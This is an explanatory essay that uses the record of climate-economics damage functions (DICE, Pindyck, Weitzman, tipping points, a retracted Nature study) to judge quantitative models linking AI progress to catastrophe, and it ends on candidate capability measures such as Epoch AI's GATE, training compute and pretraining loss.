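# Quantitative models linking AI progress to the probability of catastrophe, judged by the record of climate economics

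## What a damage function is and what one for AI would have to do

Quantitative models of AI risk are attempts to estimate the chance that AI progress ends in catastrophe, and to weigh that chance against its benefits. Catastrophe means harm on a very large scale, but studies define it differently, in terms of deaths, lost output or loss of human control. Some models multiply the probabilities of a series of premises. Others link a measured AI capability to an estimate of harm, collect expert judgments, or weigh economic growth against the risk of extinction.

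Climate economists have worked on a similar problem for more than forty years. Their main tool is the integrated assessment model, which joins a technical or physical process to the economy so that users can compare the costs and benefits of policies. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) traces the approach to work by the Yale economist William Nordhaus in 1979. It describes a loop in which the economy emits greenhouse gases, the gases warm the planet, and the warming costs the economy money. The last step depends on a damage function, an equation that turns degrees of warming into expected loss. A damage function for AI would replace degrees of warming with some measure of AI capability.

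### A climate model, link by link

The best-known integrated assessment model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which Nordhaus first developed around 1990. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) sets out the equations of the latest version, DICE-2023. The model represents the world as a single economy and advances in five-year steps.

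In the model, capital, labor and productivity determine world output. Population follows United Nations projections toward a limit of 10.8 billion, and productivity grows along a path that the modelers fix in advance. At the start, every $1,000 of output releases 0.291 tons of carbon dioxide. This ratio falls by about 1.5 percent a year even without climate policy. Governments can cut emissions further, and Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that current policy cuts them by about 5 percent.

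Oceans and land absorb some of the emitted carbon and the rest stays in the air, but the share they absorb shrinks as total emissions grow. In the comparison of carbon-cycle models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, 30 percent of a pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon remains in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tons.

Long-run warming rises with the logarithm of the concentration of carbon in the air, so every doubling adds the same amount. This amount, called the climate sensitivity, is 3.0 °C in DICE-2023, but *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Warming lags behind the rise in carbon because part of the climate system responds within a few years and part over centuries.

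Warming finally takes a share of output, and the loop closes:

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω)Y

Here Y is output before any deduction, Ω is the share lost to warming, Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions, and Q is what remains for people to consume or invest. Lower investment leaves less capital for the next period, so a loss in one period also reduces later output. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximizes everyone's welfare, chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions.

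### The damage equation

The share lost, Ω, grows with the square of warming:

Ω = ψT²

The fraction of output lost is ψT², where T is warming in degrees Celsius since 1765 and ψ is a single coefficient, so doubling the warming quadruples the loss. In DICE-2023, ψ is 0.003467, so the loss at 3 °C is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.1 percent of output.

| Version | Coefficient ψ | Loss at 3 °C | Loss at 6 °C |
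|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016R | 0.00236 | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| DICE-2016R2 | 0.00227 | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| DICE-2023 | 0.003467 | 3.1% | 12.5% |

The first row uses the losses that *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (Nordhaus 2017) gives for the original 2016 version. The slightly lower coefficient in the second row comes from *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2016, revised 2017). The text of that paper gives a loss of 7.9 percent at 6 °C, but its coefficient yields 8.2 percent.

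For the 2016 versions, Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat collected 36 estimates of damage from 27 studies, fitted a curve through them and added 25 percent for harms that the studies had left out. The 2023 figure at 3 °C is the sum of 1.62 percent from an updated survey of the literature, 1 percent from a study of tipping points in the climate system, and a 0.5 percent "judgmental adjustment" for what was still missing. About a sixth of the total is the modelers' judgment. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the curve for warming of 1 to 4 °C and warn against relying on it beyond that range, so the figures for 6 °C are extrapolations. The National Academies' *Damages Module*, a review of the three models behind the US government's carbon-cost estimates, found that damage functions rest partly on the modeler's judgment and typically extend beyond the warming that the underlying studies examined.

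In DICE-2016, the damage function is the only equation through which climate change affects society, according to *The mortality cost of carbon*. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2024), the journal version of the 2023 study, includes a run with a steeper curve that has a 9 percent loss at 3 °C. In that run, the social cost of carbon, the discounted cost of one more ton of carbon dioxide, is $124 for 2020, compared with $66 in the base run. Scheidegger calls the damage function the "most contested object" in the field, and critics object to both its data and its shape.

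### The parallel chain for AI

A chain for AI would run from investment to computing power and algorithms, then to capability, and finally to hazard and loss. The evidence for the early links is far better than the evidence for the late ones.

| Link in DICE | Counterpart for AI | Evidence for the AI link |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Investment in chips, data centers and research | Measured, with gaps, from company accounts |
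| Emissions and carbon in the air | Computing power and algorithms | Computing power measured or estimated; progress in algorithms modeled from past results |
| Temperature | Capability | Measured test by test, without an agreed unit; future levels modeled |
| No counterpart | Hazard | Guessed |
| Damage | Loss | Guessed |

"Guessed" means the number comes from judgment and no record of outcomes exists to check it against. Economists can already model the upper part of the chain, but the links below capability are harder to model. For example, GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, connects investment and computing power to automation and output.

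The cell in the table is empty because, in DICE, a given temperature always produces the same loss as a share of output. For AI, the loss may be all or nothing. Researchers fear outcomes such as human extinction and takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Climate models contain only a weak precedent. PAGE, one of the three models that the National Academies reviewed, includes an unspecified "discontinuity" that may occur once warming passes 3 °C.

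DICE could not represent extinction even with a larger coefficient. Its population path is the same at every temperature, so deaths can enter only as money subtracted from output. Its welfare formula also cannot handle zero consumption. The 2023 version values consumption per person, c, at −2/√c, which falls without limit as c approaches zero, so a planner using it would give up almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of zero consumption. Economists who model extinction therefore have to put a finite value on survival, which is a separate and disputable step.

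No AI system has taken control of human affairs, so nobody has observed a loss of this kind, either. Climate economists, by contrast, can study real harvests, storms and heat deaths at the lower end of the range of warming that DICE covers, because the planet has warmed by roughly 1.1 °C since the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who specifies a hazard for an AI takeover has to draw on argument, expert judgment or smaller incidents that may not resemble it.

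The last difference is that AI capability is itself a source of growth, while growth in DICE does not depend on carbon. The appendix to Nordhaus's *Projections and uncertainties about climate change* tabulates a 2016 baseline in which warming reaches 4.1 °C in 2100 and reduces output by 3.8 percent, yet consumption per person is still about five times its 2015 level. Clean technology can also replace fossil fuels at a known price. In DICE-2023, ending net emissions would cost 11 percent of output in 2020 and 2.7 percent in 2100. With AI, the same rise in capability that produces growth may also raise the hazard, and no one can yet say what equally capable systems without the danger would cost. A damage function for AI is therefore of little use for policy without a benefit function that takes the same capability as its input.

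A damage function for AI may also need a second input, the speed at which capabilities improve. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their equation omits harms that depend on how fast the temperature changes. Speed could matter more for AI, since a level of capability reached within a year leaves less time for testing and legislation than the same level reached over ten years.

### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

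A model of an all-or-nothing loss needs to use the probabilities of events. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The hazard rate applies this idea to time, as the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month, a world that reaches June unharmed has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in June. At the start of January, the chance of catastrophe in June is 0.95 percent (0.99⁵ × 0.01), because the world must first get through five months unharmed.

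Adding up the rate over the year gives the cumulative hazard, H, which is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over the year is

1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11.3 percent.

The probability for the year is below 12 percent because the first catastrophe can happen only once. If it happens in March, it can't also happen in April. Over ten years at the same rate, the cumulative hazard H reaches 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the formula gives 70 percent. Cumulative hazard is convenient because it can be added across periods even when the rate changes. If the monthly rate halves after June, H for the year is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, and the probability falls to 8.6 percent.

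A minimal damage function for AI combines a hazard rate h(C, s), which depends on capability C and safety measures s, with the size of the loss, L. Adding up h along the expected path of capability gives H, and the expected loss is L × (1 − e^(−H)).

This form includes the easily missed assumption that danger accumulates for as long as the world stays at a given level of capability, so a pause at a dangerous level keeps adding risk. The danger might instead come only once, when systems first reach that level, in which case the pause itself would add none.

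### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who talk about "the risk from AI" may mean how likely catastrophe is, how likely it is at a given level of capability, or how much risk would be acceptable. DICE-2023 gives a separate number for the climate version of each. Barrage and Nordhaus project that under current policies, warming will reach 3.6 °C in 2100 and reduce output by 4.4 percent. They estimate that 3 °C of warming would reduce output by 3.1 percent. Their planner, weighing damage against the cost of avoiding it, would accept 2.6 °C of warming in 2100.

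These numbers can change separately. Between DICE-2016R2 and DICE-2023, the damage coefficient rose by about half, but the projected loss in 2100 rose only from 3.8 to 4.4 percent because the newer baseline has half a degree less warming. A reader who followed only the forecast would have missed most of the change in how much damage the modelers expected from a given amount of warming.

The same confusion can hide a disagreement about AI. Two forecasters might both put the chance of takeover by 2040 at 5 percent and agree that it would require a specified level of capability. The first thinks AI has a 50 percent chance of reaching that level by 2040, and that takeover has a 10 percent chance of following by then if it does. The second puts the chance of reaching that level at 10 percent and the chance of takeover if it does at 50 percent. If AI reaches that level well before 2040 and nothing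 else has changed their minds, the first forecaster's estimate of takeover rises to about 10 percent and the second's to about 50 percent.

How much risk is acceptable depends on values as well as facts. Using the same damage equation, Barrage and Nordhaus estimate a social cost of carbon for 2020 of $32 per ton at a discount rate of 5 percent a year and $485 at 1 percent. Even if the hazard rate for AI were known perfectly, deciding how much risk to accept would still require a similar value judgment.

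Estimates built from premises, surveys and forecasting tournaments mostly address how likely catastrophe is. Risk curves estimate how likely it is at each of several levels of a measured capability. Economic models that weigh growth against the risk of extinction address how much risk would be acceptable, which has to be decided before anyone can choose the number for a proposed ceiling on monthly risk.

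## What critics and defenders of the climate models established

In 2010 the US government began using DICE and two similar models to estimate the cost of carbon emissions, and economists have argued ever since about how useful the results are. Much of the argument concerns the damage function.

### Pindyck's case

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known attack. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called the models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis", and in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he described that verdict as generous.

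He starts with the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. Economists often calculate it as

R = δ + γg

Here δ is the rate at which people discount future welfare just because it lies in the future, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The risk aversion coefficient, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Nordhaus tried to match market data with δ = 1.5 percent and γ = 2, which gives a discount rate of 5.5 percent a year if g is 2 percent. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, set δ near zero on ethical grounds and γ at 1, which gives a rate of about 2 percent.

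A loss of $100 a century from now is worth 47 cents today at a discount rate of 5.5 percent and $13.80 at 2 percent. Nordhaus estimated a social cost of carbon of $11 a ton in 2011, while Stern's results implied more than $200, and Pindyck attributes most of the gap to the choice of discount rate. Modelers who already favor a strict or a lenient policy can choose a rate that supports it.

The damage function troubles Pindyck more. No economic theory determines how output should fall as temperature rises, and weather records, which cover small fluctuations over short periods, can't show what happens to an economy in the 20 or 50 years after a rise of 5 °C. Pindyck argues that modelers therefore choose a convenient curve and set its parameters to match common opinion, which puts the loss at 1 or 2 percent of output for 2 °C and 2 to 4 percent for 3 or 4 °C. Some of that opinion is circular.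 Nordhaus supported his 2008 curve with a figure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, and the IPCC had taken the figure from a survey of several such models.

Nordhaus fitted the 2016 DICE curve to dozens of published estimates, so Pindyck's claim that the curve came "out of thin air" is too strong for the later versions. But those estimates mostly concern modest warming, and they don't determine the curve's shape at higher temperatures.

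Both papers put great weight on catastrophe. At a market discount rate, the most likely warming causes little present-value damage, so a strict policy can be justified only by the chance of something much worse. Pindyck calls it meaningless to use a damage curve fitted to mild warming to estimate the harm from 5 or 7 °C.

He goes too far, though, in writing that the models ignore catastrophe. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the models even more harshly, yet it describes a version of DICE in which Nordhaus allowed for a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation that would cost 25 to 30 percent of world output. Nordhaus gave the collapse a probability of 0.6 percent in a scenario with 3 °C of warming and 3.4 percent in one with 6 °C. The collapse accounted for about half of the total damage at 3 °C and most of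 it at 6 °C, so much of the result depended on two small, assumed probabilities.

Pindyck also objects that guesses gain authority when they come from a computer. He recalls the "Limits to Growth" simulations of the 1970s, which predicted economic decline as natural resources ran out. Their builders had ignored that rising prices reduce demand and encourage substitutes, but many people trusted the results because they came from a computer. Nordhaus was one of the economists who exposed the weakness of those simulations.

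Pindyck criticizes the models but does not oppose climate policy, and he regards early cuts in emissions as a form of insurance. He values simple models for teaching and would ask experts directly how likely a disaster is.

### Why more simulation does not help

Modelers often respond to uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, draw values at random, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015) describes how a US government working group made 150,000 runs for each of three discount rates, one for each combination of three models, five economic scenarios and 10,000 draws of climate sensitivity.

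This procedure shows how uncertainty about a parameter spreads through an equation. Pindyck objects that nobody knows the equation. Suppose the loss rises with the square of warming on one curve and with the cube on another, and both curves give a loss of 2 percent at 3 °C. At 6 °C, the first gives 8 percent and the second 16 percent. If there is a 90 percent chance of 3 °C and a 10 percent chance of 6 °C, the expected loss is 2.6 percent on the first curve and 3.4 percent on the second. A million random draws would estimate each average precisely but give no reason to prefer either curve.

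The probability distributions are just as hard to justify. Pindyck took three plausible distributions for future warming and adjusted them to have the same mean and variance, so that they differed only in shape. He found that they still implied very different sums that society should pay to avoid the warming.

The working group's worst cases came from high draws of climate sensitivity, which the group then fed into the standard damage functions. With the 2016 DICE coefficient of 0.00236, even 7 °C of warming reduces output by only 11.6 percent. Metcalf and Stock, who defend the group's work, concede that such curves do not reflect the mass extinctions and loss of land that a melting Greenland ice sheet could bring.

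### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss in a standard economic model can be infinite if the model gives serious weight to the worst outcomes. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

The argument starts from a fat-tailed probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. A fat tail means that extreme values are likely enough to dominate the average. Feedbacks are one reason to expect a fat tail, because warming melts ice and adds water vapor to the air, and both cause further warming. If a doubling would cause λ₀ degrees of warming without feedbacks, and f is the strength of the feedbacks, climate sensitivity is λ₀/(1 − f). With λ₀ at 1.2 °C and f at 0.6, it is 3 °C. Lowering f by 0.2 reduces it to 2 °C, but raising f by 0.2 increases it to 6 °C. Symmetric uncertainty about f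 therefore produces uncertainty about warming that is skewed toward high values.

Weitzman argued more generally that people have to judge from a limited record how widely the possible outcomes spread, and that once they allow for error in that judgment, the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks only slowly as the outcomes get worse. According to Pindyck, an average of the studies that the IPCC surveyed in 2007 implies a roughly 5 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C. Cai (2025) explains in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* that the IPCC's later "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C covers only 66 percent of the probability. The range therefore reveals little about the probability of extreme values.

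Utility measures how much people value what they consume. With γ = 2, the utility of consumption c is −1/c, which, like the DICE-2023 formula, has no lower limit. If today's consumption is 1, its utility is −1. Halving consumption lowers utility to −2, halving it again lowers utility to −4, and so on.

The last step multiplies each loss by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of consumption halving exactly k times is 1 percent divided by k³, which gives the distribution a fat tail.

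| Number of halvings | Chance | Loss of utility | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,023 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1 in 800,000 | 1.05 million | 1.3 |
| 30 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1.07 billion | 398 |

More extreme outcomes are less likely, but their losses eventually grow much faster than their probabilities fall, so the expected loss has no limit. A planner who maximizes expected utility would then give up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly.

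Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail has to be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk, and utility has to keep falling steeply all the way to zero consumption. In the illustration, the expected loss is small if either condition fails. It is 0.027 if each further halving of consumption is only a quarter as likely as the one before. It is about 0.011 if the original fat tail stays but γ is 1 instead of 2, because every halving then lowers utility by the same 0.69 units. Nordhaus also pointed out that if outcomes could be infinitely bad, society would have to spend without limit on any tiny risk of extinction, such as an asteroid strike, and no society does this.

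His reply removes the infinity, but if consumption can never fall below some floor, the expected loss depends largely on where the economist sets that floor, and no data can show where it belongs. In the fat-tailed example, the expected loss is 0.1 with a floor at ten halvings, about a thousandth of today's level, and 16 with a floor at twenty halvings, about a millionth. Metcalf and Stock draw a more modest lesson from the debate. They accept that the details of the theorem depend on its assumptions, but conclude that a society that dislikes risk should still be willing to pay a good deal for insurance against the worst outcomes.

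### Two curves that agree until they matter

Weitzman also proposed a different damage function. In 2012 he added a steep term to a quadratic curve of the kind that DICE used:

Loss = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The steep term is negligible at low temperatures and dominates at high ones. The table compares the full equation with a version without that term and with the quadratic curve in DICE-2023.

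| Warming | Quadratic term only | Weitzman's curve | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 99% | 50% |

At 2 °C, Weitzman's extra term adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the loss of output, far too little for any study of past weather to detect. At 6 °C, it raises the loss from 8 percent to 50 percent. Losses in DICE-2023 are slightly higher than Weitzman's at 3 °C but only a quarter of his at 6 °C, so the increase in the DICE coefficient between 2016 and 2023 did not settle the disagreement.

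Weitzman's curve, like the one in DICE, relies on judgment at 6 °C because no one has measured losses at that temperature. Cai explains that Weitzman chose the 50 percent figure because the losses in DICE at high temperatures seemed implausibly low.

### An economy that cannot collapse

Making the damage curve steeper doesn't change the model's other assumptions. Stern objected in 2013 that modelers assume the economy will keep growing whatever the climate does and then subtract damage from that growth, so people in the future end up much richer than people today even after severe warming.

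Warming could instead slow economic growth itself, and the losses would then compound. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is 7.2 times as large after a century. A one-time loss of 5 percent would reduce that to 6.9 times. If warming instead cut growth to 1.5 percent a year, the economy would be only 4.4 times as large, a loss of 39 percent. Pindyck considers an effect on growth more plausible and cites a study of 136 countries in which higher temperatures reduced growth. Metcalf and Stock are more cautious, because the response to a few hot years is weak evidence of how economies adapt over decades.

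Keen and colleagues tested Stern's objection by trying to break DICE. They raised the damage coefficient from 0.00236 to 0.18236, about 77 times its normal value. Damage peaked at 98 percent of output at only 2.3 °C of warming, and consumption per person fell below $400 a year. After a period of stagnation, the model economy started growing again. With a coefficient of 0.16236, it had caught up with Nordhaus's normal scenario by 2500. The software failed to find a solution only when they raised the coefficient to 0.19236.

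Much of this resilience comes from DICE's fixed paths for population and productivity. However poor the simulated world becomes, its workers survive and their productivity keeps rising. The planner also reacts to extreme damage by ending industrial emissions immediately. In the worst years, the economy's capital is worth 0.05 times its annual output, compared with 3.36 times in the United States in 2019. Nobody thinks a coefficient 77 times higher is realistic, but the experiment shows that no coefficient can make DICE represent famine, war or the breakdown of government.

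Keen and colleagues also criticize the data. Early damage studies assumed that 87 percent of industry would escape harm because it operates in "controlled environments", as if climate change affected only outdoor work. The critics also accuse Nordhaus of misreading a 2008 survey of climate tipping points, which he cited in support of a smooth curve. The survey, led by Keen's co-author Timothy Lenton, included a warning that smooth projections could lull society into a false sense of security.

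### The case for modeling anyway

Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock accept much of the uncertainty that Pindyck describes and expect no early agreement on discount rates or catastrophes. They defend the models on practical grounds, because officials who weigh the costs and benefits of a rule will use some value for carbon whether or not anyone models it. Leaving carbon out amounts to valuing it at zero, as a US transport agency did in 2006, and they regard zero as the one value that is clearly wrong.

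They also think explicit models make disagreements easier to locate. When the working group ran its three models side by side, the results showed that FUND gave lower damage estimates than the other two. Metcalf and Stock call the differences between the models striking, which qualifies Pindyck's claim that the choice of model hardly matters once the discount rate is fixed. The comparisons also helped trace most of the uncertainty to climate sensitivity, the damage function, catastrophes and the discount rate.

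Defenders of the models, replying to Pindyck in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, argue that the models convert temperature into losses crudely but openly, and that they draw on detailed studies of farming, energy and other sectors. Pindyck praises those studies but denies that they have much to do with the curves in the models. The argument from sector studies is stronger for FUND, which calculates losses sector by sector, than for DICE, which has a single curve for the whole economy. The defenders also admit that the models make only "a token bow" to catastrophe, which they accept as long as users know it, but their arguments don't provide a better curve for losses at 5 °C.

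Other economists have tried to build the missing catastrophes into the models. Cai reviews this work, including DSICE, a version of DICE with random shocks that he developed with Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek. In DSICE, warming can push the climate past an irreversible tipping point. Once warming T exceeds a threshold T₀, the probability of tipping in each period is

p = 1 − e^(−λ(T − T₀))

where λ sets how quickly the hazard rises with each extra degree. This is the link between a level and an all-or-nothing event that ordinary DICE lacks, and it has the same form as the formula for turning a cumulative hazard into a probability.

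Adding tipping points changes the results a great deal. In one version with five interacting tipping points, the initial social cost of carbon rose nearly eightfold. In the benchmark runs, the social cost of carbon is high while the planner can still prevent tipping and drops sharply once tipping occurs, because the planner can no longer prevent it. A smooth damage curve could never produce that pattern. The tipping likelihoods in the five-point version came from a survey of scientists, so the modelers had replaced one kind of judgment with another that was easier to inspect.

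### New data, and a retraction

Since about 2012, many economists have tried to estimate climate damage from records of weather and growth. They measure how output changes in unusually hot or wet years and project the relationship forward. Their results vary widely. *When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026) reports that some imply a social cost of carbon above $1,000 a ton, about ten times what other methods give.

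One of the most prominent of these estimates did not hold up. "The economic commitment of climate change", published in *Nature* in April 2024 by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), projected a 19 percent loss of world income by mid-century and a 62 percent loss of output for 2100. Critics described the 2100 figure as about three times the size of similar earlier estimates. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that when the critics removed the data for one country, Uzbekistan, the estimate fell into line with the earlier work.

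PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that a faulty currency conversion distorted Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999 and created a false jump in 2000. Another critic, Christof Schötz, showed that the paper had not properly accounted for similarities between regions and so understated its uncertainty. After correcting the data and adding statistical controls, the authors estimated a median loss of 17 percent, and their likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored links between distant regions with similar economies.

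*Nature* decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction. The authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025 and said they would submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

By then the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, had already put the paper's damage function into its long-term scenarios. Carbon Tracker reported at the time, in *New NGFS Scenarios Represent Progress on Climate Risk Implications for Financial Institutions*, that the network's projected losses had tripled, to 30 percent of world output by 2100 with 3 °C of warming. The estimate came from careful statistics on real data rather than a modeler's hunch, but five years of bad figures from one country still distorted it.

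Emmerling and colleagues tested damage functions against actual economic growth, using the International Monetary Fund's five-year growth forecasts, which make no systematic use of climate projections. They took forecasts for periods between 2011 and 2019, subtracted the climate losses that various damage functions implied, and checked whether the results came closer to actual growth. The best functions reduced the average error by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, or at most about 6 percent of it. Most of that improvement occurred because the Fund's forecasts tend to be too optimistic, so subtracting almost any loss helps. The most severe functions failed more clearly, because they implied that several economies should have shrunk when they did not. This counts against those functions in the near term, but it doesn't show what would happen at 3 °C.

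By contrast, more than 60 climate scientists whose judgment informed *Recalibrating Climate Risk* thought that current damage functions understate the danger. The University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies climate risk in financial markets, published the report in early 2026. The scientists expect most of the harm to come from heatwaves, floods and failures that spread between sectors, which global average temperature captures poorly. Altiorem's summary of the report, also titled *Recalibrating climate risk*, gives a recommended range for losses of 44 to 88 percent of output at 3 °C of warming, compared with 3.1 percent in DICE-2023. According to the summary, historical disaster data cannot distinguish between the competing damage functions.

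The higher range is itself based on expert judgment and depends on which experts are asked. Keen and colleagues recount a survey that Nordhaus ran in the 1990s, in which economists from outside the environmental field put the potential for a calamity at about a thirtieth of what natural scientists did. Climate scientists know more than economists about heat and ice but less about how businesses adapt, and neither group has observed an economy at 3 °C of warming.

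### Five tests

The climate dispute suggests five tests for any model that turns a measured level, whether of temperature or of AI capability, into a loss.

1. Where does the functional form come from? A modeler should be able to name the theory or evidence that selects one curve over another. If several curves fit equally well, rerunning the model with each shows how much of the result comes from the choice.

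2. Does the model extrapolate beyond its data? The check is to compare the highest level at which anyone has observed losses with the highest level at which the model makes a claim. Observed global warming is a little over 1 °C, and DICE users routinely ask about 3 or 4 °C. For an AI takeover, a modeler has to argue that smaller incidents belong on the same curve.

3. Does the tail determine the answer? Dropping the worst 1 percent of outcomes, or moving the limit on how bad they can be, will reveal this. If the recommended policy changes, the few numbers that describe the tail matter more than the rest of the model.

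4. How far do value choices drive the result? To find out, a user can hold every factual input fixed and vary the discount rate, the risk aversion coefficient and the value placed on survival across the range that informed people defend. A result that swings from $11 to $200 a ton reveals more about the user's values than about the climate.

5. Can anyone check the model against outcomes? Its builders should name in advance an observation that would count against it. Emmerling and colleagues could do this for the near-term part of climate damage. With takeover or extinction, the decisive observation would come too late to be of use, which leaves the earlier links, such as forecasts of capability and of the rate of lesser incidents, as the parts that researchers can test.

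## Measures of AI progress that could play the part of temperature

A damage curve for AI needs a measure of AI progress on its horizontal axis, where climate economists put degrees of warming. AI researchers have four main candidates: the computing power that goes into a model, a score that combines many benchmarks, the length of the tasks a model can finish, and milestones such as the full automation of coding. Economists have already built a working model around computing power.

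### GATE, an integrated assessment model without damage

In March 2025 Epoch AI released *GATE*, which it describes as an integrated assessment model for AI automation. The model has the same circular structure as DICE. Investment buys effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment.

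Research makes effective compute cheaper through better algorithms, which make every installed chip more useful, and better chip designs, which help only with new purchases. GATE also makes rapid expansion expensive, because chip factories take years to build.

Three parameters connect compute to automation: the share of tasks that AI does at the start, the compute needed to automate all tasks, and the "FLOP gap". The FLOP gap is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the point where automation takes off and the point where it is complete. Between those points, the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute.

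Suppose, for illustration, that AI does 10 percent of tasks at the start, that this share begins to rise when training reaches 10²⁸ operations, and that full automation takes 10³⁴. Each of the six tenfold increases in between then adds 15 percentage points, so a model trained with 10³⁰ operations can do 40 percent of tasks. GATE also allows more computing at run time to make up for less training. In one of its examples, 100 times as much computing at run time is worth ten times as much training, which here would raise the share to 55 percent.

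AI's effect on output depends on the tasks that AI still can't do. GATE treats tasks as complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the others add to output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI does half of them in unlimited quantity, the economy's total labor input only doubles when displaced workers stay idle, but quadruples when they all move to the remaining tasks.

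A social planner chooses how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital, in order to maximize

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) dt

Here c is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, n is population growth and γ is the risk aversion coefficient.

GATE has no term for catastrophe in this formula, in the three modules that feed it, or in its two optional add-ons. The first add-on imitates companies that ignore the benefits their discoveries bring to others. It lowers the return the planner expects from research, so the simulated society invests too little in AI. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation will go, but the only risk it adds is that AI stalls before it can do everything.

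Epoch AI's long list of GATE's limitations includes scarce training data, rivalry between AI companies and the crude treatment of displaced workers, but not accidents, misuse or loss of control. The closest thing to a physical harm in the model is a ceiling on usable computing, which represents how much waste heat the planet can tolerate.

Because of this gap, GATE can be used to estimate the welfare lost to a delay but not any benefit from it. Users can cap the size of training runs, but in the basic version the planner has already chosen the best available path, so a cap can only lower welfare or leave it unchanged. A modeler could easily add a hazard by multiplying each period's welfare by e^(−H), the probability of having survived until then, but would still have to explain how the hazard depends on effective compute.

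### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders have usually guessed too high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

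Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. Earlier studies that GATE cites found that the computing needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months, a 1.7- to 2.5-fold gain in efficiency each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that pace, 10²⁶ operations two years from now would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10²⁷ today, so a damage curve drawn in raw operations would soon be out of date.

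Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, but researchers can't measure it directly. They have to infer the algorithmic part from how well models perform, so GATE's input depends on performance measures that have their own problems. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a single figure can't distinguish an algorithm that achieves existing abilities with less compute from one that creates new abilities, and the second kind may matter far more for danger.

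Another option is to measure what training achieves. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it further to solve problems and act as an assistant. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models and proposed using them in shared safety limits. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact and that OpenAI concedes its test data are limited.

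Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show how far loss and ability can diverge. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal version of an index that merges benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

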